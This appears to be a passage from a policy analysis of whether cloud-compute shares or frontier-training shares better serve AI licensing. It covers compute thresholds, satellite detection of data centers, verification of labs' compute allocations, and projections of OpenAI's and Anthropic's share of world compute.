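A is also more useful than F for models below the frontier, some of which may be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using thresholds only to pick out models for closer examination. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train. A single server with eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that many operations in about a year, and customer checks aimed at large training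 runs would not detect a run that small.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and says that such improvements have massively reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training methods, including reasoning training, also differ in how much capability they add for the same compute. As the compute needed for an older capability falls, a regulator tracking that capability would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in more and more of the world's chips.

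Developers don't need to train a model if they can download one. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That model, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At typical rental prices, $1,000 pays for only 330 to 670 GPU-hours. A rule about cloud customers could in principle cover some of this use, but only if it required checks on very small customers too.

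### Known developers can still hide their runs

A low F may matter less if the developers that own their clusters are few and easy to find. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that nobody can inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training. A government could license each owner and leave cloud companies to watch for newcomers.

This argument is right about the owners, but a regulator also needs to know what they are training. Large sites are easy to find in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for rows of backup generators, a substation and cooling equipment outside the buildings, then estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI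 mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be at sites of less than 100 megawatts, which are easier to miss. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

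The next table shows how large a site must be for a run that lasts 100 days at 40% of peak speed. It assumes about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, roughly the figure for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

| Size of run | H100e needed | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 24 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 240 megawatts |

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs a site that satellites would probably find, unless the developer splits the run among smaller sites. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP does not need such a site, because a site of 20 to 30 megawatts could host a run of about that size. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies have been looking for sites in this power range to meet immediate demand.

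Even a perfect map of data centers wouldn't show what the chips are doing. One-tenth of Meta's Prometheus site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 38 days while the rest served users, and the buildings would look the same from above. Network traffic might help, because chips that serve customers need a constant internet connection, while training usually draws on data stored at the site. But the traffic data would have to come from the operator, which isn't independent of the developer when the developer owns the cluster. The data also wouldn't reliably distinguish a final run from the experiments before it.

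Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs, and proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. A licence could require Google, Meta and SpaceX to report their allocations and have them verified. Those requirements would make a low F much less of a problem, but satellite images and a list of owners can't replace them.

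### Which share suits which aim?

The best denominator depends on what the regulator is trying to find or control.

| Aim | Proper denominator | Closer share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unlicensed entrants | Chips that a newcomer could rent or buy | A, leaving out chips that large companies keep for themselves | Smuggled chips and suppliers that don't check |
| Checking known frontier developers | Frontier training runs, by count or FLOP | F | Secret runs, especially on in-house chips |
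| Governing inference | Capacity used to run models | A | Differences in how well chips handle inference |
| Tracking the spread of older capabilities | All compute that could train or run a model with that capability | A | Small clusters and downloaded models |

A licensing scheme could easily have more than one of these aims. It would then need more than one figure, because a cloud rule could be good at finding newcomers and still miss half of frontier training.

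### Will the two shares converge?

A and F could become more alike if frontier developers take over most of the world's compute. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI and Anthropic's share would grow from 20% to about 80% within five years if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. At those rates, they would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and the later years look doubtful. The two companies' share would rise from 63% to 84% in the fifth year, so everyone else's compute, including Google's and Meta's, could grow by only about 30% that year.

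The result also depends heavily on the growth rates. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's compute was growing 2.6-fold a year rather than threefold, while spending on compute was growing about fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If chips keep giving about 30% more computing per dollar each year, the two companies' compute could still quadruple annually. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so threefold growth is a reasonable lower estimate.

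| Yearly growth, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yearly growth, world | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

Growth in the world's AI compute could slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales of new capacity are decelerating, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

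Forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts this year, 50 next year and 70 the year after, with the two companies taking half of the additions by the end of 2027.

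The companies' reported plans are much smaller. Parekh gives Anthropic's capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and the company has forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If OpenAI reaches 12, the two would add about 11 gigawatts in 2027, less than a quarter of Patel's 50. Anthropic's plan also implies that its growth will slow. Even if its compute grows 1.4 times as fast as its power capacity, as OpenAI's did in 2025, it would grow about 2.7-fold in 2027 and perhaps 2.2-fold in 2028. Anthropic's share of the world total would level off or fall unless the rest of the industry slowed too.

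Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But once the two companies use most of the industry's chips, they can't keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

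If the two companies did reach 80% of the world's compute, A would depend mainly on how much of it they rented. A would be at least 80% if they rented all of it and at most 20% if they owned all of it. But A would not determine F. Suppose the two companies did all the world's frontier runs on chips they owned, which made up 4% of the world's compute, and rented their other 76%. A would then be at least 76%, while F would be zero.

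The two shares could still end up close. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept renting nearly all their compute and also did most of the frontier training, A and F would both be high. But A would be good evidence of F only if final runs took up a large part of the companies' compute. OpenAI has been moving away from that, putting a smaller share of its compute into R&D in 2025 than in 2024.
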